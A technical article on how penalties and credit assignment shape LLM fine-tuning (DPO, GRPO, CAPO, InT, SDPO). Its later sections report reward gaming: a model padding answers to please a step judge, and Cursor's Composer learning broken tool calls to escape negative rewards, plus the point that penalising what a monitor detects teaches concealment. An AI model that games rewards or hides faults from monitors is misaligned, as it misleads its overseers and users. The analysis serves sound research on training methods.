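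Ren and Sutherland (2024) found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that penalising an answer the model would hardly ever have given, like answer D in the first example, moves most of the lost probability to the answer that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the model's probability is concentrated on a few answers and when the penalised answer is less likely.

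Ren and Sutherland trained small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked several kinds of answers to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find out what had become more likely, they took the model's most likely next token at each point in the preferred answer and added up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model had put much more probability on its most likely tokens, whether or not anyone preferred them. This may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

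Their remedy is to train the model to imitate both answers in each pair before DPO, so that the rejected answer is no longer unlikely when the penalties start. This makes the model slightly worse at first. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred its answers to those of an ordinarily trained model 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. Claude 3, also acting as judge, preferred them 47% and 60% of the time.

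DPO makes smaller updates on pairs that the model already separates well, which should limit squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, finds that this is often not enough when the rejected answer is easy to reject. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplified mathematics as Ren and Sutherland and notes that several of the effects it predicts also appear in real language models.

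The penalties in DPO may still be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examines the effects of praise and penalties separately. Penalties had no clear effect on the model's final results on familiar kinds of data, but they affected its results on unfamiliar data later in training. This may partly explain why DPO does better than plain imitation on new kinds of data.

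### When the preferred answer loses probability

If four answers each had their own independent score, DPO could never make the preferred answer less likely, because it would raise that answer's score, lower the rejected answer's score and leave the other two unchanged. In a real network, the scores depend on shared parameters, so changing one also changes others.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the probability of preferred answers likelihood displacement. They produced it with one-word answers to just one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted probability towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

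This can happen because of how models compute scores. A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another list for each token. It scores a token by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

Suppose one of the numbers measures disagreement, and "Yes" has −2, "No" has 2 and "Never" has 3. Training that favours "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1 here, towards agreement. With a step size of 1, the score of "No" falls by 2, that of "Never" falls by 3, and that of "Yes" rises by 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows, as intended, but if the probabilities started at 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", the probability of "Yes"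 rises to 86%.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how likely a pair is to cause displacement. If $s^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred answer and $s^-$ is the sum along the rejected one, the measure is

$$s^+ \cdot s^- - \lVert s^+\rVert^2.$$

A higher value means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different values of this measure, the preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher values and gained probability in groups with low values. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

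Displacement can also partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two answers to every unsafe request in a dataset, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. It fell by similar amounts on requests not used in training. When they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted values of their measure, the refusal rate rose.

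### Wrong answers that are mostly right

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a milder form of displacement in GRPO. For each problem, they made a single update based on eight answers, measured how the probability of each right answer had changed, and reset the model. Some right answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. Most of these gained much more probability when the penalties for wrong answers were removed.

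The correct answers that gained the least probability belonged to problems where an answer marked wrong was nearly correct, or was correct but in the wrong format. In one example, the model had to count the odd prime numbers below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalised every token of this answer equally, including the correct steps.

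The stall occurs because GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every step in it. In the earlier group of eight answers, the two right ones had advantages of +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. A step that appears in all eight gets a total of +1.5 from the right answers and −1.5 from the wrong ones, which cancel. A step that appears in one right answer and four wrong ones gets a total of −0.25, so training makes it less likely even if it is sound.

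A stall is not always harmful, since a step that appears in every answer can't separate right answers from wrong ones. This may be why dropping all penalties did not help overall. Dropping them made most of the stalled right answers more likely but lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five mathematics tests from 41.1% to 39.8%.

Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalties on selected tokens. Their method compares hidden embeddings to find the tokens in wrong answers whose penalties most suppress the probability of right answers. These tokens often came from correct steps, as did "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in the example. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar score for identifying harmful tokens before an update. Methods that locate the wrong step would address the same problem more directly.

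Softening these penalties raised average scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five comparisons, but the evidence is weak. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-3B, and it came entirely from solving five more of the 40 problems on the AMC test, a 12.5-point rise. The model's scores on two of the larger tests fell.

### Plausible and crude wrong answers

The work on displacement suggests that developers should be wary of penalising answers that resemble good ones. But Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that models learn most from such answers. They reason that a model soon learns to avoid obvious errors, while a convincing wrong answer shows it a distinction it can't yet make.

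A copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to give convincing wrong answers. It earned the highest rewards for answers that had the required format and coherent reasoning but reached the wrong result. A reward model scored these answers almost as highly as correct ones. Most of the errors in the trained model's answers were wrong facts, theorems or definitions, while ordinary wrong answers mostly contained faulty logic.

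Di and colleagues used both kinds as rejected answers in DPO, on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The preferred answers were the models' own correct ones. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and two tests of science questions. (The published averages divide the sum of the seven scores by eight, so these are corrected.)

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
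|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| With DPO on ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| With DPO on plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible wrong answers did better than ordinary ones on all three models, but they beat reinforcement learning alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. That is a relative gain of 1.0% to 1.7%, less than the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. The damage from ordinary wrong answers may also have had little to do with reasoning. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, they cut the two weaker models' scores from above 30% to 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had learned something false about science should still score about 25%, so these models may have stopped giving readable answers.

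Di and colleagues also applied DPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without reinforcement learning first. Penalising plausible wrong answers raised its average on the mathematics tests from 33.3% to 34.5%. When they left out the reward model that had made the wrong answers convincing, the average fell to 32.3%. When they no longer required the answers to be wrong, it fell to 27.0%, presumably because DPO was now penalising correct answers, the same harm that a verifier's false negatives cause.

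These findings are compatible with Razin and colleagues' if it matters how the two answers in a pair are similar. Two refusals are both acceptable, so the difference between them is unrelated to what the developers wanted to teach. A correct proof and a proof with one false theorem may look just as similar, but they differ in correctness, which is what matters. Di and colleagues did not report whether their preferred answers became less likely, so plausible wrong answers may cause some displacement and still improve test scores.

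### When penalties help and when they harm

Penalising a wrong answer helps when the model is likely to give that answer and a good answer is almost as likely. It is more likely to do harm when the model would hardly ever give the penalised answer and its most likely answer is also wrong, or when the penalty falls mostly on features that good answers share.

Penalties alone are limited because they rely on the model already having a good alternative. Suppose D is the right answer in the first example, with a probability of 1%. The model gives A and is penalised, then gives B and is penalised again. A is now at 64%, above its initial 60%, because the second penalty added more to it than the first removed. D is still at about 1%. Praise for D would raise it to 4% in one step, but the model would have to produce D first, which happens once in a hundred answers. Penalties alone therefore suit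 a model that already does fairly well, like the Qwen models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The researchers acknowledge that other model families may respond differently.

A model trained on its own answers is partly protected from squeezing, because it rarely gives an unlikely answer and so is rarely penalised for one. But GRPO penalises wrong answers most heavily when they are rare. Deng and colleagues show that if a share $p$ of the answers to a problem is right, each wrong answer has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. That is −0.38 when one answer in eight is right and −2.65 when seven are. In the second case the model's most likely answer is probably right, so squeezing probability towards it helps. But if the verifier accepts a common wrong answer, a rare right answer can receive the same large penalty, making the wrong answer even more likely.

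## Finding the faulty step in a long failed attempt

Suppose a language model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 6 or by 8, and writes a ten-step solution. In the first six steps, it sets up the problem and correctly finds 166 multiples of 6 and 125 multiples of 8. It then has to subtract the numbers it has counted twice. These are the multiples of 24, but in the seventh step the model takes them to be the multiples of 48. The last three steps are correct arithmetic on the wrong number, and the model answers 271 instead of 250. The verifier marks the answer wrong, but the mark doesn't show that the mistake was in step seven.

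### How GRPO spreads the blame

GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, makes no attempt to find the step. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and answer $i$ gets a mark $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Its advantage is

$$A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s_r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average mark and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of its marks. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. In the objective that Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) give in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, each token contributes

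$$\min(\rho A_i,\ \tilde\rho A_i).$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and $\tilde\rho$ is the same ratio clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Training tries to increase the average contribution, taken first over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The clipping is the safety limit that Shao and colleagues blamed for the effect of random rewards.

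If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so right answers get +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. All ten steps of the counting solution get −0.58, including the six sound steps before the mistake and the three valid ones after it. If the steps are equally long, 90% of the penalty falls on steps without a mistake. Averaging over the tokens in each answer also makes the penalty on each token ten times weaker in a 3,000-token answer than in a 300-token one. Some versions of GRPO omit this step.

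### When more attempts repair the damage

When a sound step appears in every answer, GRPO's positive and negative feedback on it cancels out. Suppose the model writes the same first six steps in all eight answers, then makes a mistake at the seventh step in six of them. The mistake gets only negative feedback and the correct seventh step only positive feedback, so GRPO distinguishes the faulty step from the sound ones before it without a separate search for the error. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) accept in *InT* that credit assignment is usually not a problem when answers are short and the model produces enough right ones to contrast with the wrong ones.

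Long, hard problems meet neither condition. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It solves 90% of ten-step problems, 37% of 100-step problems and 0.7% of 500-step problems. With eight answers per problem, about 95% of the groups for a 500-step problem contain no right answer, so GRPO learns nothing from them. When one answer succeeds, it rarely contains the same correct steps in the same words as the failures, so the penalties and rewards for those steps cancel only roughly.

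Yang and colleagues ran into this problem on a set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems, where more than 80% of groups had no correct answer at the start of training. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find the first error in failed attempts. In more than 60% of cases, that error came after the 50th step, so an outcome reward would penalise at least 50 correct steps along with the mistake.

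### Dividing the reward in hindsight

The least demanding remedies add no new information and only redistribute the final reward across the steps of finished attempts. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to predict the final reward from the attempt so far. The change in the prediction at each step becomes that step's reward. Suppose the network predicts a 60% chance of success throughout the first six steps of the counting solution, 5% after the seventh, and 0 at the end. The seventh step then gets −0.55 and the last −0.05. These rewards resemble the temporal-difference errors in the two-door example once the value estimates are accurate, but RUDDER doesn't have to move blame back one step at a time.

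Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares how often the learner takes an action overall with how often it took that action in attempts that ended a certain way. By Bayes' rule, for attempts that failed,

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{failure})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{failure} \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the model writes "48" in 20% of attempts and fails in all of them, and writes "24" in the other 80% and fails in a quarter of those. It fails in 40% of attempts overall, so the ratio for "48" is 1/0.4 = 2.5. An action the model takes in every attempt has a ratio of 1 and gets no blame.

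Both methods need attempts that differ at the step being judged. If the model writes "48" every time, the ratio at that step is also 1, so the mistake receives no blame.

### Running the attempt again from the middle

A program can return to any point in a written solution by giving the model the text up to that point and letting it continue. VinePPO, a method from 2024, does this to estimate how good each intermediate point is. Suppose five of eight continuations from the end of step six reach the right answer, but none of eight from the end of step seven do. Step seven then has an estimated advantage of 0 − 5/8 ≈ −0.63.

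*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes VinePPO as replacing an unreliable learned value model with direct estimates, made by running continuations from intermediate points in an answer, and as needing a huge amount of computation. With eight continuations from each of nine intermediate points, assigning blame in a ten-step answer would take 72 extra runs. A 500-step answer would take nearly 4,000.

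Re-running also depends on the model sometimes succeeding. Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that their model had failed in 128 tries and ran 32 continuations of a failed attempt at each. The model solved 31 of the problems when it started just before the first mistake and 29 when it started just after, so this measure barely distinguished a sound partial solution from a flawed one. The model evidently couldn't get past the difficult step even when it had another chance.

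### Step scores and their mistaken labels

A process reward model learns to score steps, so training doesn't have to re-run every attempt. It needs examples of good and bad steps. People can label the examples, which is expensive, or a program can label them by re-running attempts, which introduces its own errors.

Suppose the program labels a step good if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If the model corrects the "48" mistake in 10% of continuations, the chance that the wrong step is labelled good is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. On a harder problem, where only 5% of continuations succeed even from a sound step, the chance that the sound step is labelled bad is $0.95^8$, or 66%. Collecting more labels of the same kind won't remove these errors, because they are systematic: false positives occur where the model recovers easily, and false negatives where the rest of the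 problem is hard.

Xie and colleagues add that the result depends on which model writes the continuations, since a step may be harmless for one model but cause another to fail. They also cite evidence that process reward models tuned to pick the best of several answers end up giving more weight to the final answer than to sound reasoning. Yang and colleagues report that one series of process reward models took about three million attempts to train. Even an accurate score only shows that "48" was bad, so the learner still has to find "24" by itself.

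### Asking a larger model to mark the wrong steps

CAPO (Credit Assignment Policy Optimization) has a general-purpose language model read each answer and list the wrong steps. Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, at least ten times larger than the models being trained. They gave it the correct final answer, so it only had to find where the solution went wrong. They also told it to judge each step by itself, so that a valid step using an earlier wrong result would not count as wrong. In the counting solution, an accurate judge would mark only step seven.

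The judge reads each answer four times. Under one voting rule a step counts as wrong if all four readings flag it, and under another if at least two do. Each token then gets the reward

$$R_t = 2r - \mathbb{1}[\text{token } t \text{ is in a wrong step}],$$

where $r$ is the answer's mark and the last term is 1 or 0. CAPO subtracts the average over all tokens in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The next table applies this to the group of eight, assuming that every wrong answer has one wrong step in ten and that all steps are equally long.

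| Advantage | GRPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in right answers | +1.73 | +1.67 |
| Sound steps in wrong answers | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| Wrong steps | −0.58 | −1.51 |

CAPO therefore still penalises the sound steps in a failed answer, but somewhat less than GRPO does. It penalises the mistake about 2.6 times as much as GRPO does. A sound step that appears in all eight answers gets a total of +0.63 under CAPO, compared with 0 under GRPO.

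Xie and colleagues compared CAPO with GRPO on four models. They also ran a version of GRPO in which a model replaced the rule-based verifier but still gave one mark per answer. The table gives average percentage scores on four mathematics tests for the two larger models and on three for the smaller ones. CAPO uses the rule that two readings are enough.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with marks from a model | CAPO |
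|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.8 | 28.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3-3B | 21.6 | 21.2 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3-1B | 13.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 |

CAPO's largest gain over GRPO was on Qwen2.5-7B, but GRPO had not measurably improved that model on these tests from the 31.3% it scored before any reinforcement learning. On three tests of general reasoning, CAPO and GRPO scored about the same. Most of Llama-3-3B's gain came from AMC, where its score rose from 16.9% to 26.8%, while its score on AIME fell.

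A model's marks did not help when they applied to the whole answer, which suggests that the step-by-step judgements matter. But CAPO also changes how heavily training penalises failed answers. A useful comparison would penalise the same number of randomly chosen steps. If that worked equally well, the location of the mistake would not explain the gain.

### Replacing the first wrong step

InT (Intervention Training) also supplies a better step. Yang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, attempt the problems and correct its own attempts. They gave it a failed attempt and a reference solution, and told it to check each step, find the first wrong one and write a replacement. In the counting solution, the replacement for step seven would be that a number divisible by both 6 and 8 is a multiple of 24.

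Yang and colleagues chose the first mistake because later ones often follow from it. Comparing two solutions is much easier than solving the problem, so the model can often correct an attempt at a problem that it can't solve. Replacements for the faulty step were typically under 200 tokens long, compared with nearly 7,000 for a full attempt. They discarded replacements that gave away the final answer.

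On the 334 problems from the re-running test, the model solved 80 when it continued from the replacement, compared with 29 when the mistake stayed in. It solved only 47 when it wrote the replacements without the reference solution. With replacements from a larger model in the same family, it solved 101. Yang and colleagues also report that the average success rate rose 22-fold, from 0.07% to 1.56%. But if each problem had 32 continuations, solving 29 problems implies a rate of at least 0.27%, so the counts of solved problems are the safer comparison.

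Yang and colleagues then trained the model to write the replacement step on its own. From about 4,500 hard problems, they kept 1,076 whose replacement had led to at least one right answer in 32 continuations. The model learned to imitate the correct steps before the mistake, followed by the replacement. This training makes the replacement more likely, which lowers the probability of the original mistake without penalising it directly.

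Yang and colleagues varied which parts of the corrected attempt the model learned to imitate, then counted how many of 235 training problems it could solve. It solved 202 with their preferred version, which included the replacement and the sound steps before it. Leaving out the sound steps reduced the number to 162, perhaps because the model then reached the difficult point by a different route and the replacement no longer fitted. Also imitating the continuation after the replacement reduced it to 111. Yang and colleagues think copying a complete solution leaves the model less room to explore.

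After this preparation, the model went through ordinary GRPO for 400 updates. The table compares it with models that had other preparation or none. The last column averages four tests of competition mathematics, two with one try per problem and two with eight. (The published average also includes the training problems, which these figures leave out.)

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench, % | Average of four tests, % |
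|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| With the start of a reference solution as a hint | 16.9 | 29.9 |
| After imitating reference solutions | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| After imitating its own rewritten solutions | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| After InT | 25.6 | 34.9 |

On IMO-AnswerBench, a test of 40 problems, reinforcement learning alone improves on the untrained model by 11.8 points, and InT adds another 2.2. The gain of nearly 14 points in the paper's abstract combines the two. Across the four tests, InT's advantage over reinforcement learning alone is 3.0 points.

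The comparison with rewritten solutions is more informative, because the same model wrote them using the same reference solutions. Training on one corrected step did better than training on a whole corrected solution by 6.2 points. But locating the mistake may not explain the whole difference. Text from InT is mostly the model's own, and Yang and colleagues found that the more likely the original model was to produce a training text, the better the trained model did. They did not compare InT with a process reward model because no good one was available for the Qwen3 models they used.

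InT resembles a takeover, except that the correction isn't late. The attempt is written down, so the correction can be inserted at the step where the error began.

### A hint at the faulty turn

The problem is larger for coding agents, because one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. An attempt is made up of turns, in which the agent writes a message or calls a tool, such as a file search, and reads the result. In May 2026 the software company Cursor released Composer 2.5, a coding model it had trained partly with written corrections at individual turns.

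Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets the error "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, and if the attempt succeeds, an outcome reward reinforces the faulty call.

To correct a faulty turn, Cursor inserts a short hint into the text just before it, such as a reminder that lists the available tools. The program then computes the model's probabilities for that turn both with and without the hint. For that turn only, training moves the probabilities without the hint towards those with it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also continues on the whole attempt.

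Suppose that without the hint, the model gives the missing tool a probability of 70%, a suitable tool 20% and everything else 10%. With the hint, these become 5%, 85% and 10%. A plain penalty on the missing tool would raise the probabilities of all the alternatives according to how likely they already were. The hint instead moves probability from the missing tool to the suitable one and keeps everything else at 10%.

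Cursor used the method on behaviour ranging from coding style to how the model communicates, but published no separate test of it. Composer 2.5 was also trained on harder tasks and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so its benchmark results don't show what the hints contributed. The announcement doesn't explain how Cursor finds the faulty turns, which is the hard part of the problem.

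### Tests of learning from one's own corrections

Cursor's method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate what it would do with extra information in its prompt. Three papers from January 2026 test versions of this idea. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses expert demonstrations as the extra information, so its results don't apply to feedback about failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues use reference solutions. SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), is closest to Cursor's method because it can use error messages. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) also distinguishes feedback from reference solutions.

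In SDPO, the model answers a question $x$ and receives feedback $f$, which can be an error message, one of its own successful answers to the same question, or both. The program then goes through the original answer $y$ and gives each possible next token $v$ the advantage

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. With the probabilities in the tool example, the missing tool would get −2.6 and the suitable one +1.4. In an example from the paper, a model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The advantages were close to zero along most of the answer and stood out where the model had set the end of the range.

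Hübotter and colleagues also tested whether SDPO benefits only from the extra information in the feedback or also from assigning blame to particular tokens. In one version, they averaged the advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, and the version with separate advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position did better still. These results suggest that both the extra information and the token-level blame helped.

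The kind of feedback also mattered. On 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 39.9% with error messages and other program output alone, 42.6% with its own successful answers alone, and 48.3% with both. GRPO reached 41.2% with somewhat longer training, so program output alone was no better than GRPO.

Unfortunately, Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same programming problems, holding back only half of the test cases for each. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost over 200 updates.

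| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

With SDPO, the models learned to solve the problems they had trained on but became slightly or much worse at others. The earlier test of where blame falls used the original setup, so it shows only that precise blame helps a model master its training problems. On science questions and tool use, where Hübotter and colleagues had kept training and test questions separate, Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO and GRPO did about equally well on the subject the models had trained on. But SDPO lowered accuracy on the other subjects in four cases out of five, by 7 to 17 points on average.

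The results with reference solutions have a different weakness. Zhao and colleagues' method beat GRPO by 42.5% to 37.7% on their smallest model, but on the two larger ones it was ahead only at its best point in training. Adhinarta and colleagues found that removing the reference solution hardly changed the probabilities the model was learning to imitate. Most of the effect came from the imitated version having its long-reasoning mode on while the version in training had it off.

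SDPO can still be useful when the only goal is to solve one hard problem. Hübotter and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on one programming problem at a time while the model tried to solve it. On nine very hard problems, this found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling. GRPO would have had nothing to learn from until the first success. But they left out problems that no method solved, and the only aim was to solve the problem used for training.

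These findings don't show whether Cursor's hints work, because Adhinarta and colleagues tested self-distillation by itself, while Cursor combines it with reinforcement learning on the final result. A model may also generalise better from a reminder about which tools exist, which applies to many tasks, than from the solution to a single programming problem. A direct test would train one model with hints at the faulty turns, a second with the same hints at random turns and a third with none, then compare them on new tasks.

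### When the judge is wrong

The more precisely a method places blame, the more it depends on the accuracy of the judge that locates the mistake. Suppose a judge flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of sound ones. In a ten-step answer with one mistake, it makes on average 0.8 correct flags and 0.45 false ones, so 64% of its flags are right. In a 100-step answer with one mistake, it still averages 0.8 correct flags but makes almost five false ones, so only 14% are right. Blaming individual steps is therefore least reliable in long attempts, where outcome rewards also work worst.

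Voting helps if the errors are random. Requiring four independent readings to agree would remove nearly all the false flags, though it would catch only 41% of the mistakes. But four readings by the same model aren't independent. If the judge misunderstands a theorem, it may flag correct uses of that theorem every time. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the best voting rule varied by model. Requiring all four readings to agree was best for Llama-3-1B, but for Qwen2.5-7B it did slightly worse than accepting any single flag.

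A learner can also earn reward from the judge without solving the problem. When Xie and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong step from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote longer answers and earned more reward per token, but solved fewer problems. It had learned to fill its answers with easy, correct steps. With a penalty of 5, a wrong step in a successful answer gets 2 − 5 = −3, while every step of a failed answer with no flagged steps gets 0. CAPO therefore gives the final result twice the weight of a wrong step.

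InT is less exposed to this kind of gaming, because the model corrects its attempts once, before reinforcement learning starts, and never earns a reward for a judge's approval. But if the mistake is in step four and the model replaces step seven, training makes the faulty fourth step more likely. Requiring at least one successful continuation should remove most such cases, because few attempts recover from an uncorrected mistake.

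In SDPO the judge is the learner itself. Adhinarta and colleagues cite studies in which a model with the extra information could not reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Other studies they cite found that such a model uses fewer words like "wait", so training towards it discourages the learner from going back over its own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that words of style outweighed mathematical ones in the training signal, and had to cap their influence. Letting the judge change with the learner can also make training less effective. When Hübotter and colleagues did this without restraint, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down, whereas accuracy reached 48.8% with a judge frozen at the start.

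CAPO and the second stage of InT keep the final mark as the main reward, which limits the damage from a bad judge. But this protection depends on the mark being correct. CAPO's judge also relies on the answer key, so a wrong key may lead the judge to report a mistake in a sound solution.

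## Learning to avoid the penalty instead of the mistake

A delivery robot loses a point for every second that a sensor detects grass under its wheels. It can stop the penalty by driving off the lawn, by tipping itself up so that the sensor no longer reaches the grass, or by driving into the pond, which ends the attempt. Training strengthens whichever of these the robot happens to try (psychologists call this negative reinforcement), but only driving off the lawn corrects the fault. Penalising what a monitor detects can therefore teach a learner to conceal its faults instead of correcting them.

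### Ending the attempt to stop the cost

An agent stands ten steps from a goal worth +10 and one step from a pit worth −10. Reaching either one ends the attempt, and every step costs $c$. Without discounting, the two returns are

$$G_{\text{goal}} = 10 - 10c, \qquad G_{\text{pit}} = -10 - c.$$

The pit has the higher return when $9c > 20$, so the agent prefers it once $c$ exceeds about 2.2. (With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5.)

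| Cost per step | Return from the goal | Return from the pit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −10.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −11 |
| 2 | −10 | −12 |
| 3 | −20 | −13 |

With a penalty of 3 per step, the agent assigns credit correctly. The designer presumably added the penalty to make the agent hurry, but falling into the pit is the quickest way to stop incurring it.

An agent that is still learning may turn to the pit at a much lower step penalty $c$. If it wanders and needs 41 steps on average to find the goal, wandering is worth $10 - 41c$, and the pit is better once $c$ exceeds 0.5. At a step penalty of 1, the ten-step route would beat the pit by 11 points, but an agent that has settled on the pit may never discover it.

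In a well-known example from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, a robot moves around a grid of three rows and four columns, with a wall in one square and two exits, worth +1 and −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, lists the robot's best policies for different step penalties.

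| Cost per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (each step earns a reward) | Never leave |
| 0 to 0.0221 | Take no risk of slipping into the −1 exit, even if this means pushing against a wall |
| 0.04 | Take the longer, safer route and accept a small risk |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and accept more risk |
| Above 1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |

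The last threshold is only approximate. Solving the equations directly shows that from the starting corner, the robot already heads for the −1 exit once the penalty per step exceeds about 1.56. From one square right beside the −1 exit, it also takes that exit once the penalty exceeds about 1.65, although Gao says it chooses the +1 exit from there whatever the penalty.

Some versions of the example, including the one in Hahsler's *MDP*, attach the penalty to moves instead of squares. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, this raises the value of every ordinary square by 0.04 (from 0.705 to 0.745 at the start) but doesn't change the best moves.

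A designer could lower the step penalty, but the agent would then have less incentive to reach the goal quickly. Increasing the pit penalty also helps. If falling into the pit is worth −100, the agent prefers the goal until the step penalty exceeds 12.2. But where moves can slip, a larger pit penalty also makes the agent more cautious, like the robot that pushes against a wall.

Another remedy is to put the agent back at the start after a fall and let the attempt continue. The agent then loses points by falling without saving any steps, so it heads for the goal however large the penalty per step. Knox and Stone used a similar change to stop positive circuits from being worth more than finishing. The change is easy to make in a simulation, but falling into the pit may destroy a real robot.

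### How Composer avoided bad marks

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two cases in which Cursor's coding model, Composer, learned to avoid the penalty instead of the mistake. Cursor trains Composer partly on live use. It collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, then updates and tests the model, and can release a new version about every five hours.

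At first, Cursor discarded examples in which its model, Composer, had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these calls never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain how training could strengthen examples that it never used. The softmax update may explain this, though this is a reconstruction. Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero. On a task that the model usually fails, its genuine attempts have negative advantages, and each penalty on them raises the score of the broken call.

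Suppose on a hard task, the model makes a broken call 2% of the time and otherwise makes a genuine attempt, which always fails. If each failure has an advantage of −1 and the step size is 1, the probability of a broken call rises to about 3% after 10 failures, 8% after 20 and 62% after 28. The program never rewards the broken call, but penalising genuine attempts makes it more likely. On easy tasks, rewards for genuine attempts would make broken calls rarer. The habit would therefore develop mainly on tasks the model tends to fail, which fits what Cursor saw.

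This explanation assumes that the program compares each reward with a baseline that depends partly on other tasks, such as the average reward across many users. If it compared several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, the advantages of the genuine attempts would average to zero and the effect would mostly disappear. But a user typically makes a request only once, so Cursor may not have had several attempts to compare.

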